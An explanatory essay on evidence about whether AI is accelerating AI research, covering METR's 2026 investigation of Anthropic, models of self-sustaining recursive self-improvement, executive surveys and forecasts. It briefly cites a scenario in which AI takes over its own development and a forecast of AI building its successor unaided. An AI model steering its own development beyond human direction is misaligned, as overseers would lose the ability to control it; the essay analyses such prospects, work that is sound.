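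In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an AI agent that does research to a robot that helps people pick apples but reaches only the low branches. The harvest jumps when the robot arrives, but once the low branches are bare, progress again depends on people with ladders, or on a taller robot. A burst of discoveries by AI could therefore be the start of a lasting acceleration or a one-off gain, and the two would look much the same in the first year.

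The most detailed evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had access to internal data and staff from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but was very unsure of this figure.

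Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. If it was, some of the acceleration is only a return to normal.

The result also depends on unreleased models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. He thinks the internal data rule this out (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The difference matters because one new technique would produce a single jump followed by the old pace, while a lasting increase in pace needs a continuing cause.

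### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Even if AI has doubled the pace of AI research, progress need not keep accelerating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, and combines them in a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic. Suppose each improvement makes possible another 0.6 times as large. The total effect is then

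1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + … = 2.5

times the first improvement, and the process dies out. If the number is above 1, each round is larger than the last. The paper adds that this can begin before anyone sees faster progress, and that progress can be fast without it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to estimate whether AI has crossed the threshold. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress speeds up while human labour, computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. In their model this requires

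a × b × c > 1

where a is how much algorithms improve in response to research effort, b is how much research effort increases as AI becomes more capable, and c is how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve. They estimate a at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Past data on computing power and scores on Epoch's index put c at about 6.5, so b must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

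Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when there was no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain.

Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and labour is only one input to research. But the figure is an average, so if the first few points added almost nothing and the latest ones much more, AI could already be near the threshold. In October, Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, though METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

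In a research note on the project, METR (2026) calls the calibration very loose and says a long, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out. Cunningham and colleagues discuss several reasons it might fade, including shortages of computing power and data, but they also think the feedback is getting stronger. Their calculation is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration up to mid-2026, and much weaker evidence about 2027.

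### The economy and the forecasts

So far there is little sign of acceleration outside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Ivan Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives. Nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, a century of progress in a decade would raise productivity by about 45% in three years.

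This doesn't refute their argument, which is about the period after AI matches human researchers. As the example of research effort growing 25-fold a year illustrates, an economy could look ordinary until shortly before AI transforms it. For the same reason, ordinary statistics can't support the argument either. For now, they are what we would expect if AI were one more useful technology that takes decades to spread.

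Forecasts differ partly because people forecast different events. Cunningham and colleagues cite a pilot study from August 2025 in which METR asked how likely growth in effective compute was to speed up threefold by 2029. The median AI expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. These forecasts could both be right, because a system might be able to build its successor even if a chip shortage prevented the threefold speedup. Clark is one person with a stake in the outcome, and METR's study was only a pilot.

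Early results have not shown which forecasters to trust. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Mowshowitz also says that METR's estimate puts AI several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development. Naam uses data from real work at OpenAI and finds AI far behind the same scenario. Each side can cite a measure that favours it until forecasters agree on one in advance.

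### From speed to influence

All of these measurements concern the speed of change. To connect speed to a period's influence on history, MacAskill and Moorhouse add the premise that human decisions won't speed up as much as technology. They imagine the century after 1925 compressed into a decade, with the Manhattan Project taking three months to produce the bomb dropped on Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis lasting 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that deciding within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

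Haste makes mistakes more likely, but people can correct them later unless the decisions become locked in. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this could happen if, for example, a sudden advance gave political elites a brief surge of power and they used it to capture institutions. For the present to be a turning point, people alive now must also be able to recognise such decisions and improve them.

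Suppose there is a 40% chance of explosive progress within 20 years, a 20% chance that it would lead to irreversible decisions, and a 25% chance that people today could make those decisions better. The chance of all three is 2%. If new measurements raised the first figure to 80%, the combined chance would double to 4%. The other two figures depend on politics, institutions and human foresight, which neither Epoch's index nor METR's time horizons measure.
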